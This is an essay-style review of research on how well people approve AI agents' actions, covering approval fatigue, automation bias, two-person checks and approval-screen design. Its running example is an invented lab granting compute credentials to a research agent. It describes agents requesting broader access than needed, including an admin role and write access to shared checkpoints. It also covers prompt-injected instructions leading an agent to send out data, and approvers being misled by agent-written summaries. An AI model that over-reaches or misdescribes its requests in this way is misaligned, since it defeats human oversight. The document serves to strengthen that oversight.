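Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in small steps, and to report the occasional double step. They missed about one in six double steps during the first half hour and about one in four during the second.

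Repeated approvals may lose scrutiny partly because people's minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the participant had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between rare and common targets. The researchers still concluded that rarity probably has some direct effect too.

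This doesn't fit well with the idea of a shifting threshold, because someone whose attention has drifted will miss a target however strict they intend to be. Both accounts may be right under different conditions. Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback, and Caruso and colleagues found smaller threshold shifts in experiments without feedback. For a compute approver, the two accounts suggest shorter sessions if attention has drifted, and clearer requests or different incentives if the threshold is too high.

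The evidence on time pressure is weaker. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between searches with short time limits and those with none, but the searches with short limits were often easier in other ways, which could hide an effect. In a game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players made about 409,000 decisions to approve or deny an AI coding agent's commands under time pressure. They improved over the first few commands and then missed more threats towards the end. The game's developer suggests that the dwindling time may have caused the later misses, but nobody can separate haste from fatigue without an untimed version of the game.

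### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest controlled study of people approving an AI agent's actions. In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user for permission before it takes actions such as running a command.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but approving it did not run anything dangerous.

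Only 143 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Sampling error alone could shift that rate by about two percentage points either way. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The fall in the refusal rate from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue, but it explains few of the wrong approvals because the rate was already low early in the session. If the whole group had refused the command at the early rate, about 179 testers would have refused it instead of 143, so the decline explains roughly 36 of the 910 wrong approvals, or 4%. Some testers may have brought habits from years of clicking through prompts at work, so fatigue in a broader sense could explain more. Still, limiting prompts per session would have prevented few of this group's wrong approvals.

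Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people at different points and does not show that any one tester got worse. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest and least careful from the start. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to make the switch, or how many testers were in the early and late groups.

The test environment may also have lowered the catch rate, because a tester who believed that nothing of value was at risk had little reason to refuse. People who know they are being evaluated often take more care, but these testers may have put that care into the coding, which they presumably thought was the point of the exercise.

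People seem much more likely to catch dangerous commands when they expect them. Players of the scalex.dev game, who knew they were looking for threats, missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands. Anthropic's testers, who had no such warning, approved 86.4% of clearly dangerous ones. Threats made up about 34% of the commands the players saw, while each tester saw only one threat. The comparison is rough because the game used different commands and attracted volunteers interested in the subject, but the gap is far larger than the one between early and late prompts in Anthropic's study.

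Anthropic also had an interest in the result. The article announces that an automated reviewer will replace manual approval as the default for most subscribers, and reports that this reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Simon Willison, a programmer and outside commentator on the security of such tools, accepted the finding about people. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), he asked for independent confirmation only of the company's claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

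Researchers with no product to sell have also found that people approve many actions they should refuse, though at lower rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, and the 34 people who had to decide on every action allowed 40% of these oversteps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which half the requests were malicious. Reviewers with a conventional prompt approved 55% of the malicious requests.

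The catch rates in these two experiments, 60% and 45%, are much higher than the 13.6% in Anthropic's. Signal detection theory predicts a difference in this direction, because harmful requests were common in both experiments. But reviewers did worse in the one with the larger share of harmful requests, so the difficulty of the task matters too.

Yan's results also suggest that fewer prompts do not automatically bring more scrutiny. Another group, who set rules in advance, saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but the lighter load did not make them stricter. They approved 67% of the oversteps that reached them. The groups are not strictly comparable, because this group's own rules had selected the prompts they saw.

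### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and infers that many of them click without reading. The approval rate alone cannot support that inference. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of prompts and someone who never reads them will approve 100%. A company that tracks only approval rates would struggle to tell the two apart. It needs to measure the share of harmful requests its approvers catch, which requires knowing which requests were harmful.

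Within the same product, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a piece of work, compared with 3% of individual prompts, so they are evidently willing to say no.

This gap may arise because users read plans more closely than other requests, which come up more often and describe the work in terms users care about less. Users may also have more reason to reject plans, since rejecting even a safe one is a normal way to ask for a different approach. The 39% figure therefore shows that people engage with plans, but not that they would catch a dangerous one. Nobody seems to have tested this by adding a harmful step to a plan.

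If engagement is the reason, a compute approver might do better with one request that describes the whole experiment and explains why it needs each permission than with separate prompts for processors, storage and checkpoints. A single request would also mean fewer decisions, but one unjustified permission could be easier to overlook in a long, otherwise sensible plan.

Many users avoid the decision altogether. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point turned off the prompts or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. The 97% figure excludes actions allowed by those settings, so it understates how much goes ahead without a person looking.

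### Why practitioners say they approve

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. The practitioners' explanations match several causes found in experiments.

A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and familiarity was the main reason. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". This could be habituation or a reasonable conclusion from many harmless requests, and the person may not know which.

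Interviewees also mentioned volume and deadlines. The same interviewee saw no way to go through every request. Another, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, described reading nothing and testing the result afterwards. A third often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish something. These accounts suggest that haste affects real work and not just timed games, though they don't measure how much time pressure lowers the catch rate.

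Practitioners also reported saving their attention for requests that looked serious. About 77% said they check more carefully when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% when a request is unexpected. Interviewees were less careful in a controlled environment, which supports the suspicion that Anthropic's testers would have been more careful with their own projects.

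However, people are poor judges of their own attention. Nearly half of the respondents believed that they read permission requests carefully, and 70% said they pay close attention to permissions. Some of them probably overestimate themselves. An AI developer should not rely on its approvers to assess how well they examine requests.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt did not show what the command would do (a few reports involved both). One user switched off a protection against deletion so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

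People tend to report disasters rather than the times a prompt worked, so these numbers don't measure how often review fails. They do show that tired users approve the next prompt and also change the settings so that no prompt appears. The equivalent at a computing cluster would be an approver who grants a research agent a month of broad access to avoid seeing its requests every day.

### From coding prompts to compute credentials

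A coding agent may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, usually for a single command, and the user decides in seconds. The invented company's approvers have up to 12 minutes per request, and a grant of hundreds of GPUs looks more serious than a command that lists files. Catch rates from coding studies therefore do not apply directly to these approvers, and Anthropic's figure of 5% caught after 50 prompts is probably too low for an approver who uses the time available.

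Of the four causes, the bias towards approving when harmful requests are rare is the most likely to carry over to people who issue compute credentials, because it depends on how often requests are harmful, not on how quickly prompts arrive. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

Even in slow, careful work, radiologists missed more cancers during routine screening than in a session where half the cases showed cancer. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a summary on HealthManagement.org, reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, they missed 12%.

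Giving people more time may not solve the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe's group tried to reduce misses. One was forcing people to respond more slowly, which did not help, although Caruso and colleagues cite another experiment in which a forced delay did reduce the shift. A minimum reading time for compute requests therefore might not help, since an approver can wait two minutes without thinking about the request.

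The comparison with visual search is limited because a tumour may be barely visible, whereas anyone can find the line of text requesting write access. The approver has to decide whether the request is justified. The rarity of targets has also shifted people's thresholds when they match faces or classify cells, so it probably affects this kind of judgement too. But miss rates from mammography or luggage screening can't be used to estimate how many bad compute requests get through.

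Approvers should still habituate, but more weakly. In a study by Vance and colleagues, phone users saw permission warnings only when they installed apps, yet heeded them less within three weeks. An approver with 40 requests a day sees the same form nearly 9,000 times a year. The allocator at Bristol makes far fewer decisions and should habituate less.

Loss of concentration depends on how the company organises the work. Spending twelve minutes on varied reading for each request is unlike watching a clock face. Saving up all 40 requests and clearing them in the last hour of the day, at 90 seconds each, is much more like it. Time pressure depends on whether approving requests is the approver's main job or an interruption to it.

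The higher stakes should make approvers more careful, but only where they can see those stakes. In Yan's study, people who had to approve or reject each action allowed 88% of unrequested calls to an airport but only 21% of unrequested public posts about the user's travels. The research agent's request for write access looks routine, so the approver may not examine it closely enough.

An AI developer could measure its approvers' catch rate by adding test requests that they ought to refuse. The issuing system would block these grants whatever the approvers decided. Real harmful requests would be too rare to measure the rate, at about nine a year in the invented company. Tests might also improve performance. Only one of Wolfe's seven methods raised detection, and it used short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also produced more false alarms,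 which at a computing cluster would mean more delays to legitimate experiments.

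## Relying on an automated recommendation or a second approver

A screening program or a colleague may catch something the approver would have missed, but both also give the approver a reason to look less closely. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how much worse people's own checking gets when they have this kind of help.

### Two kinds of error in flight simulators

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A person makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite contradictory information.

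*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button when the aircraft passed a marker or a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges were always accurate.

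The session contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, and students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%). Students without it missed 3% of the same events. On six other occasions, the aid gave recommendations that the map or gauges contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six wrong recommendations, and only one student followed none.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Knowing that the aid made mistakes was therefore not enough to make them check it. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

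Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A company that looked only at average accuracy would keep such an aid, and would probably be right to, but it would not notice how poorly its staff did when the aid failed.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found both errors among professional airline pilots in a more realistic simulator. The pilots missed about half of the failures that the automation did not announce. They also generally shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although their other instruments showed no fire.

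In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research, along with work on complacency, which is poor monitoring of a machine that usually works. They argued that automation bias and complacency are both largely problems of attention, because people with several things to do stop watching whatever the machine seems to be handling. They concluded that these problems affect experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

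People in a simulator have only seconds to respond while also operating a joystick. Someone who approves credentials at a desk as their main job will probably do better. An approver who handles requests between meetings is closer to Parasuraman and Manzey's description.

### Professionals who receive wrong AI advice

Doctors are a better comparison for compute approvers because they are trained to judge a case and can spend minutes on it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced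 ones.

Advice from language models has a similar effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, 44 physicians trained in the use of AI diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult a model's advice. Those whose advice contained errors in three cases scored 73% on average, and those with error-free advice scored 85%. The trial does not show how either group would have done without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that includes this comparison. Correct advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice lowered their accuracy well below its level without AI.

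Results from real clinics are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which some doctors had help from an AI chatbot. A classifier did little better than chance at telling those doctors' clinical notes from the notes of doctors who worked without the chatbot, so the doctors do not seem to have copied the AI's assessments wholesale. But the test did not isolate cases in which the AI was wrong, which are the cases that matter for automation bias.

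Wrong advice was also unusually common in the experiments, appearing in 30% of the later mammograms and half of the written cases. A screening program for compute requests would presumably be wrong much less often. Its users would have more reason to trust it and less practice at noticing its mistakes, so the doctors' results do not necessarily exaggerate the problem.

### What an approver can infer from a "low risk" mark

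Suppose the research agent's request arrives marked "policy check passed". The approver can infer that it satisfied whatever rules the program applied, such as limits on budget and duration, and doesn't need to check those again. But those checks don't establish whether the experiment needs write access to the checkpoints, and an approver who sees "passed" may not think to find out.

"Low risk" is vaguer, and its value depends on how often the program gives this mark to harmful requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the program marks 95% of harmless requests and 40% of harmful ones as low risk. About one marked request in 2,400 is then harmful, so the mark should reduce the approver's suspicion by a little more than half. But if the program ignores storage permissions, a request whose only fault is the write access will get the mark as often as a harmless one, so the mark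 is no evidence about that fault.

A wrong "low risk" mark can cause both kinds of error at once. The approver doesn't look for a problem because the program didn't report one, and the mark also reads like advice to approve. A more exact label, such as "budget and duration within limits, storage permissions not checked", would at least show the approver what still needs checking. Nobody seems to have tested such labels on people who approve credentials.

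### Accountability, training and explanations

Experiments on accountability have had mixed results. Mosier and colleagues told some of their pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more conscientious. In a later experiment, which Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000, accountability helped when students had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An AI developer that holds its approvers accountable only for how quickly they respond should not expect this benefit.

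Parasuraman and Manzey's view of training is more negative than some of the evidence supports. In a second experiment, Skitka gave one group the usual instructions, told another that they must verify every recommendation, and taught a third about automation bias and how to avoid it. On average, the third group followed 2.59 of six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 in the first group and 3.31 in the second. Neither the order to verify nor adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen message had a reliable effect.

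None of this training reduced omission errors. A possible reason is that a wrong recommendation gives the user something to check, while an aid that does not flag a problem gives no cue. If so, teaching approvers about the bias may help when a program wrongly recommends a grant but not when it fails to flag the write access. The physicians in the 2025 trial had general training in AI, and wrong advice still lowered their scores.

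Another approach is to tell people when the advice is likely to be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three other language models, shown with a green, amber or red light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

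The traffic light is itself an automated recommendation, so some physicians may have improved by following better automated advice rather than by thinking harder about the case. If people who approve compute requests merely obey a similar warning light, it will help only with the problems its software can detect.

Explaining a program's reasoning does not reliably reduce people's bias toward accepting its recommendation, and sometimes increases their trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. But in 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported that explanations did reduce overreliance in a maze-solving task when they made the AI's answer much easier to check.

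Both results make sense if people weigh the effort of checking against its value. A paragraph explaining why a request is low risk gives the approver more to read and may not make the request easier to check. A line that shows the requested permission next to the permissions used in the original experiment would let the approver see the difference in seconds.

### Whether two people catch more than one

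Skitka's second experiment also compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other worked on multiplication problems, and both were responsible for watching the instruments. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the individuals. An experiment of this size could have missed a modest benefit, but there was no sign that adding a partner halved the errors. In a related NASA simulation, two-person crews of pilots also showed automation bias, though that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

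One explanation is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when other people share the task. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) measured it in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. They asked 36 people, almost all students, to supervise an automated chemical plant on a computer while doing two other tasks. In each of 144 trials, participants could check the automation's diagnosis by opening the raw data. Those who worked alone made a full check in 112 trials on average, compared with 85 for those who believed they shared the job with a partner.

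Each pair covered 125 of the 144 trials between them, which was not reliably better than the 112 that one person covered alone. With only nine pairs, the study could have missed a real gain. Each partner checked 85 trials. Two people checking that many at random would cover about 119 between them, so the partners did not duplicate each other's checks more than chance would predict. If each had checked 112, they would have covered about 137. This suggests that pairs lost most of the advantage of a second person because each partner checked fewer trials.

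Feedback on individual performance can restore the effort. In two later experiments in Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the task found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the pairs did no better than individuals. When people sharing the task expected to hear how they had done personally, they found about as many failures as people working alone, and the pairs did better. An AI developer could do the same by telling each approver privately how many test requests they caught, since a score for the pair would not have this effect.

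### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have much more experience with the two-person rule. Many require two nurses to verify a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug, dose and patient without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as by reading out the dose and asking for confirmation.

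Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking reduces errors. Only three of the studies were of good quality, and two of those measured its effect on errors. In one, researchers watched 1,058 administrations in a Finnish hospital and found substantially fewer errors where nurses had double-checked. The other was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, in which the researchers planted a wrong drug and a wrong dose. Every double-checking pair caught the wrong drug, compared with 54% under single-checking. Double-checking also caught the wrong dose more often, 33% compared with 9%, but that difference could be due to chance. The two groups also handled different drugs, and nurses may take more care with one drug than the other.

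Two-thirds of the double-checking pairs missed the wrong dose even though they followed the rule. Checking a dose requires calculation, unlike spotting a wrong drug, which is visible on the label. Similarly, two compute approvers may notice a request for ten times the usual number of GPUs but overlook an unnecessary permission.

Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of them (1%) and a primed check for 92.5%. They almost always complied, but the required checks did not significantly reduce errors. The estimates were too uncertain to rule out a useful benefit, and 36 independent checks were too few to show whether that kind of check works.

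When nurses double-checked a dose without being required to, errors were less likely and less serious. The nurses may have chosen doses where a colleague's opinion would help, or those who asked for a check may have been more careful anyway. Checks took an average of 6.4 minutes. At that rate, a second approver at the invented company would spend more than four hours a day on its 40 requests.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, describes nurses priming one another to satisfy a two-signature rule when people and time are short. One nurse saw no point in repeating the whole process for a familiar dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A compute approver could reason the same way about a request to rerun an experiment that a colleague approved last week, and miss that the new request includes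 write access.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip these checks and found reasons including interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. They advise hospitals to define what an independent check is, require it mainly in riskier situations, and provide enough staff to do it. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, in its reply to Koyama and colleagues' review, also defends independent checks when hospitals use them judiciously.

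At an AI developer, the second approver probably sees in most cases that a colleague has already signed the request, and perhaps reads the colleague's comment, before deciding. This can prime them to agree. Hiding the first decision until the second person has made theirs would be an easy improvement. The checks would still not be fully independent, because both people might rely on the same "low risk" mark or the same misleading text from the requester.

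### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose a system issues a credential only if two approvers both approve the request, and each approver misses a harmful request with probability m. If their errors are independent, both miss it with probability m². For example, if each misses one harmful request in ten, both miss the same one only once in a hundred requests. That probability is higher if the approvers tend to miss the same requests.

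The correlation r measures how strongly their errors coincide. It is 0 if one approver's miss says nothing about whether the other will miss the same request, and 1 if they always miss the same ones. Count a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. Each approver's result then has an average of m and a variance of m(1 − m), and the covariance between the two results is r times that variance. The probability that both miss is the product of the averages plus the covariance:

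m² + r·m(1 − m)

The table gives the pair's catch rate, which is 1 minus this probability, for three kinds of approver. The first row uses the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, and the second uses the 45% that reviewers achieved in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. The third row is for the hypothetical approver who treats a wrong approval as 1,000 times worse than a wrong refusal.

| Catch rate of each approver | Pair's catch rate if errors are independent (r = 0) | Pair's catch rate if r = 0.5 | Pair's catch rate if r = 1 |
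|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 25% | 19.5% | 13.6% |
| 45% | 70% | 57% | 45% |
| 84% | 97% | 91% | 84% |

A second approver can't fix a process in which people hardly look at the requests. Even if approvers' errors were fully independent, a company would need five people as inattentive as Anthropic's testers to catch just over half of harmful requests. Two careful approvers who each catch 84% of harmful requests will together miss 2.6% if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they will miss 9.3%, more than three times as many.

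The formula treats m as fixed, but social loafing raises it. If each approver's catch rate fell by a quarter when they knew about the other, as in Cymek's later experiments, it would drop from 84% to 63%. Two independent approvers would then catch 86%, hardly more than one person working alone. Cymek and colleagues also cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which sharing the task lowers each person's reliability by about 15%. In this calculation, two or three people still do better than one, but a large enough crew does worse.

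Two approvers also refuse more harmless requests, since either can block a grant. The approver who catches 84% of harmful requests also refuses 16% of harmless ones. Two such approvers with independent errors would refuse 29%, or nearly 12 harmless requests a day at the invented company instead of about six. Some of the extra safety therefore comes from being stricter.

Nobody has published a value of r for people who approve compute credentials. A developer could estimate it by sending the same test requests to both approvers separately. If each missed 40 out of 100 and both missed the same 28, r would be (0.28 − 0.16) ÷ 0.24, or 0.5. A few dozen tests would give only a rough estimate, but it would show whether a second signature adds much.

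### What a second approver still prevents

Security standards recommend a second approver mainly to stop dishonest people, not to catch honest mistakes. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) includes a control called dual authorization, or two-person control, which requires two authorized people to approve a privileged command before it runs. NIST says this reduces the risk from insiders, and it advises rotating approvers for the same reason.

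In a separate control on changes to important systems, reproduced in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, NIST expects both approvers to have the expertise to judge the change and to be accountable for it. A company that adds an untrained colleague as the second approver may satisfy the two-person rule without gaining a second opinion.

Dual authorization works well against an approver who wants to issue a credential for private use, or an intruder who has stolen one approver's account. Neither can complete the grant alone, as long as the issuing system enforces the rule and one person cannot control both accounts. The second approver does not need to be good at judging experiments, but the protection weakens if they sign whatever a colleague has signed, because an intruder can then steal one account and wait for the second signature.

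The second approver can counter that attack by checking whether their colleague really approved the request, which a phone call to a known number will settle. This is much easier than establishing whether an experiment needs write access. Even a careless second approver provides some protection, because an insider must show the request to another person and risk being questioned.

Rotating approvers offers less protection against a misleading request from an AI agent than against a fraud planned by two people, because the agent doesn't need an accomplice. If all the approvers on the rota rely on the same "low risk" mark, changing who is on duty will not help them catch a request that was wrongly marked.

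NIST also warns organisations to consider the risks of dual authorization when public safety requires an immediate response. At a computing cluster, one person should therefore be able to revoke a credential or stop a job, even if granting a credential takes two. When the requester is an AI agent, the usual rule leaves only one human approver, so a dishonest approver or a stolen account would be enough to get a credential issued. Protecting against either requires two people in addition to the agent.

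## When the approver sees only a summary

A second approver does little good if both people read the same incomplete description. The research agent in the invented case describes its request as "rerun failed experiment". The description is true, but an approver can learn very little from it about what the credential would let the agent do.

### From the description to the grant

The issuing system signs the grant rather than its description, and the table compares the two. Besides the processors, hours and write access that the agent requested, the grant includes a role and automatic renewal.

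| Part of the grant | What an approver might assume from "rerun failed experiment" | What the credential would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Researcher on one project | Training maintainer, a role for staff who look after several teams' models |
| Scope | About as many processors as the failed run used | 256 GPUs |
| Duration | As long as the run takes | 72 hours |
| Renewal | None | Automatic, until someone cancels it |
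| Storage rights | Reading the experiment's data and writing to its own folder | Writing to the checkpoints that other teams train from |

The assumptions in the middle column are all reasonable, but three of the five are wrong. The cluster can enforce the permissions in a credential but not the purpose given in its description. It will accept any job that fits within 256 GPUs, even if the job is unrelated to the failed experiment.

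Automatic renewal can matter more than the size of the grant. If nobody cancels the credential for 30 days, the agent can use 184,320 GPU-hours, ten times what the approver thought they were granting.

The role is the hardest part of the request to judge. A role is a named bundle of permissions, which saves administrators from listing each one. An approver who doesn't know what the bundle contains can read the whole request and still not learn that the role grants write access.

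Anthropic describes an internal incident of this kind. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only billing access, which should let a person view bills but not change anything. Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control over the account. An automated reviewer detected the mismatch and blocked the action, so no human had to decide whether to approve it. An approver who saw only "set up billing access" would have had no reason to object.

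Anthropic does not explain why Claude chose that role. Claude could have chosen it without intending to mislead, because a very broad role is a quick way to make sure a task will work. A single case cannot show how often such mismatches occur.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which AI agents build and submit workflows, which is similar to requesting compute. In one of its settings, the user must confirm every workflow an agent submits. Agents can freely edit files in the user's workflow and data folders, but need confirmation to change anything elsewhere. Under that rule, the research agent would have to ask for the write access separately from the GPUs, whereas a single approval covers both when they are included in one role.

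### Omitted details, the requester's wording and combined requests

Every summary omits something, which matters when the decision depends on the missing detail, as it does with the write access. A request form with one text box and a menu of roles can cause such an omission even when everybody is honest.

A longer description may not help if the requester writes it. An agent that has misunderstood its own request will pass on the misunderstanding, and one with a reason to mislead will leave out whatever might cause a refusal. In both cases the approver sees a plausible description and has nothing to check it against.

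Some harm also appears only when several steps are combined. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is on the approved list and the file name looks ordinary, so the user cannot tell from this request that sending the report would break the rule.

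The researchers distinguish cumulative violations, which arise from a combination of requests, from local ones, which a reviewer can recognise from a single request. At a computing cluster, one credential might let an agent read a confidential dataset and another might let its jobs send files outside the company. Each could have a good justification, but an agent holding both could export the dataset. Two approvers who each see only one of the requests could both decide sensibly and still allow the export.

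Showing the approver the exact request reveals details that a summary omits. The approver also doesn't have to rely on the requester's wording, if the text comes from software the requester cannot influence. The screen must also include relevant history to reveal a harmful combination of requests.

### An experiment with four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues tested how much these additions help. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests from an AI agent, six legitimate and six harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

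One group saw a short description of each action. Another group also saw its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. A third group saw those details, the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The last group saw the same facts as the third, but with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated just above the buttons. In the invoice example, volunteers in this group read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. This was not labeled a violation, so they still had to compare the effect with the instructions.

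| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with consequences assembled | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

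Most of the drop in approvals of harmful requests came from giving people the facts. Approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when people saw the full log instead of the short description, and by another 8.3 points when the consequences were gathered on the screen.

That last difference is statistically uncertain. Adjusting for task type and other factors gives an estimate of 7.9 points fewer harmful approvals, but the data are compatible with anything from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. People decided about five seconds faster with the assembled consequences than with the log, and that difference is slightly more certain.

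People with fuller screens also refused more legitimate requests, so they may simply have been stricter. Signal detection theory can separate strictness from better judgement. If each group is treated as a single approver, sensitivity (d′), which measures how well approvers tell harmful requests from legitimate ones, rises from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the assembled consequences. If the short-description group had refused legitimate requests as often as the group shown the consequences, it would have caught about 57% of harmful requests instead of 45%. The group shown the consequences caught 76%, so more than half of the gain seems to have come from better judgement.

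Harmful requests would be much rarer at a real cluster. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the approver treats a wrong approval as 100 times worse than a wrong refusal, the best threshold would catch about 11% of harmful requests at the first group's sensitivity and 34% at the last group's. A better screen would triple the catch rate, but the approver would still approve most harmful requests.

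The assembled screen did not help with every kind of violation. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the assembled screen, the same as with the plain log. The researchers suggest that one sentence may be too compressed for such cases, but the numbers are too small to settle the matter.

The statements that people saw were also correct, but an AI developer could not count on that. In a separate test without participants, the software that supplies the statements detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported that it lacked evidence on the other six. An approver who relied on a wrong but confidently worded statement would be showing the automation bias that the screen is supposed to reduce. Hossain and colleagues therefore link each statement to the recorded events behind it and show where evidence is missing. They have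 not yet tested whether people notice a wrong statement.

The order of the four screens probably applies to compute requests better than the percentages do, because approvers at a cluster know their own systems, while the volunteers were judging unfamiliar scenarios. But even an expert would need to see the write access to object to it.

### Fifteen language models as approvers

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested the effect of replacing the requesting agent's description with a trusted display, an approval screen that software outside the agent's influence generates from the actual request. Fifteen language models from nine vendors acted as approvers. Each judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked similar, first with only the agent's description and then with the trusted display.

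The models caught 30% of the harmful requests from the description and 98% from the display, and every model improved. In one request, an agent asked to send a report to the user's boss, as instructed, and also to an outsider. All 15 models approved it when they saw the description, which mentioned only the boss, and refused it when they saw the trusted display, which listed both recipients.

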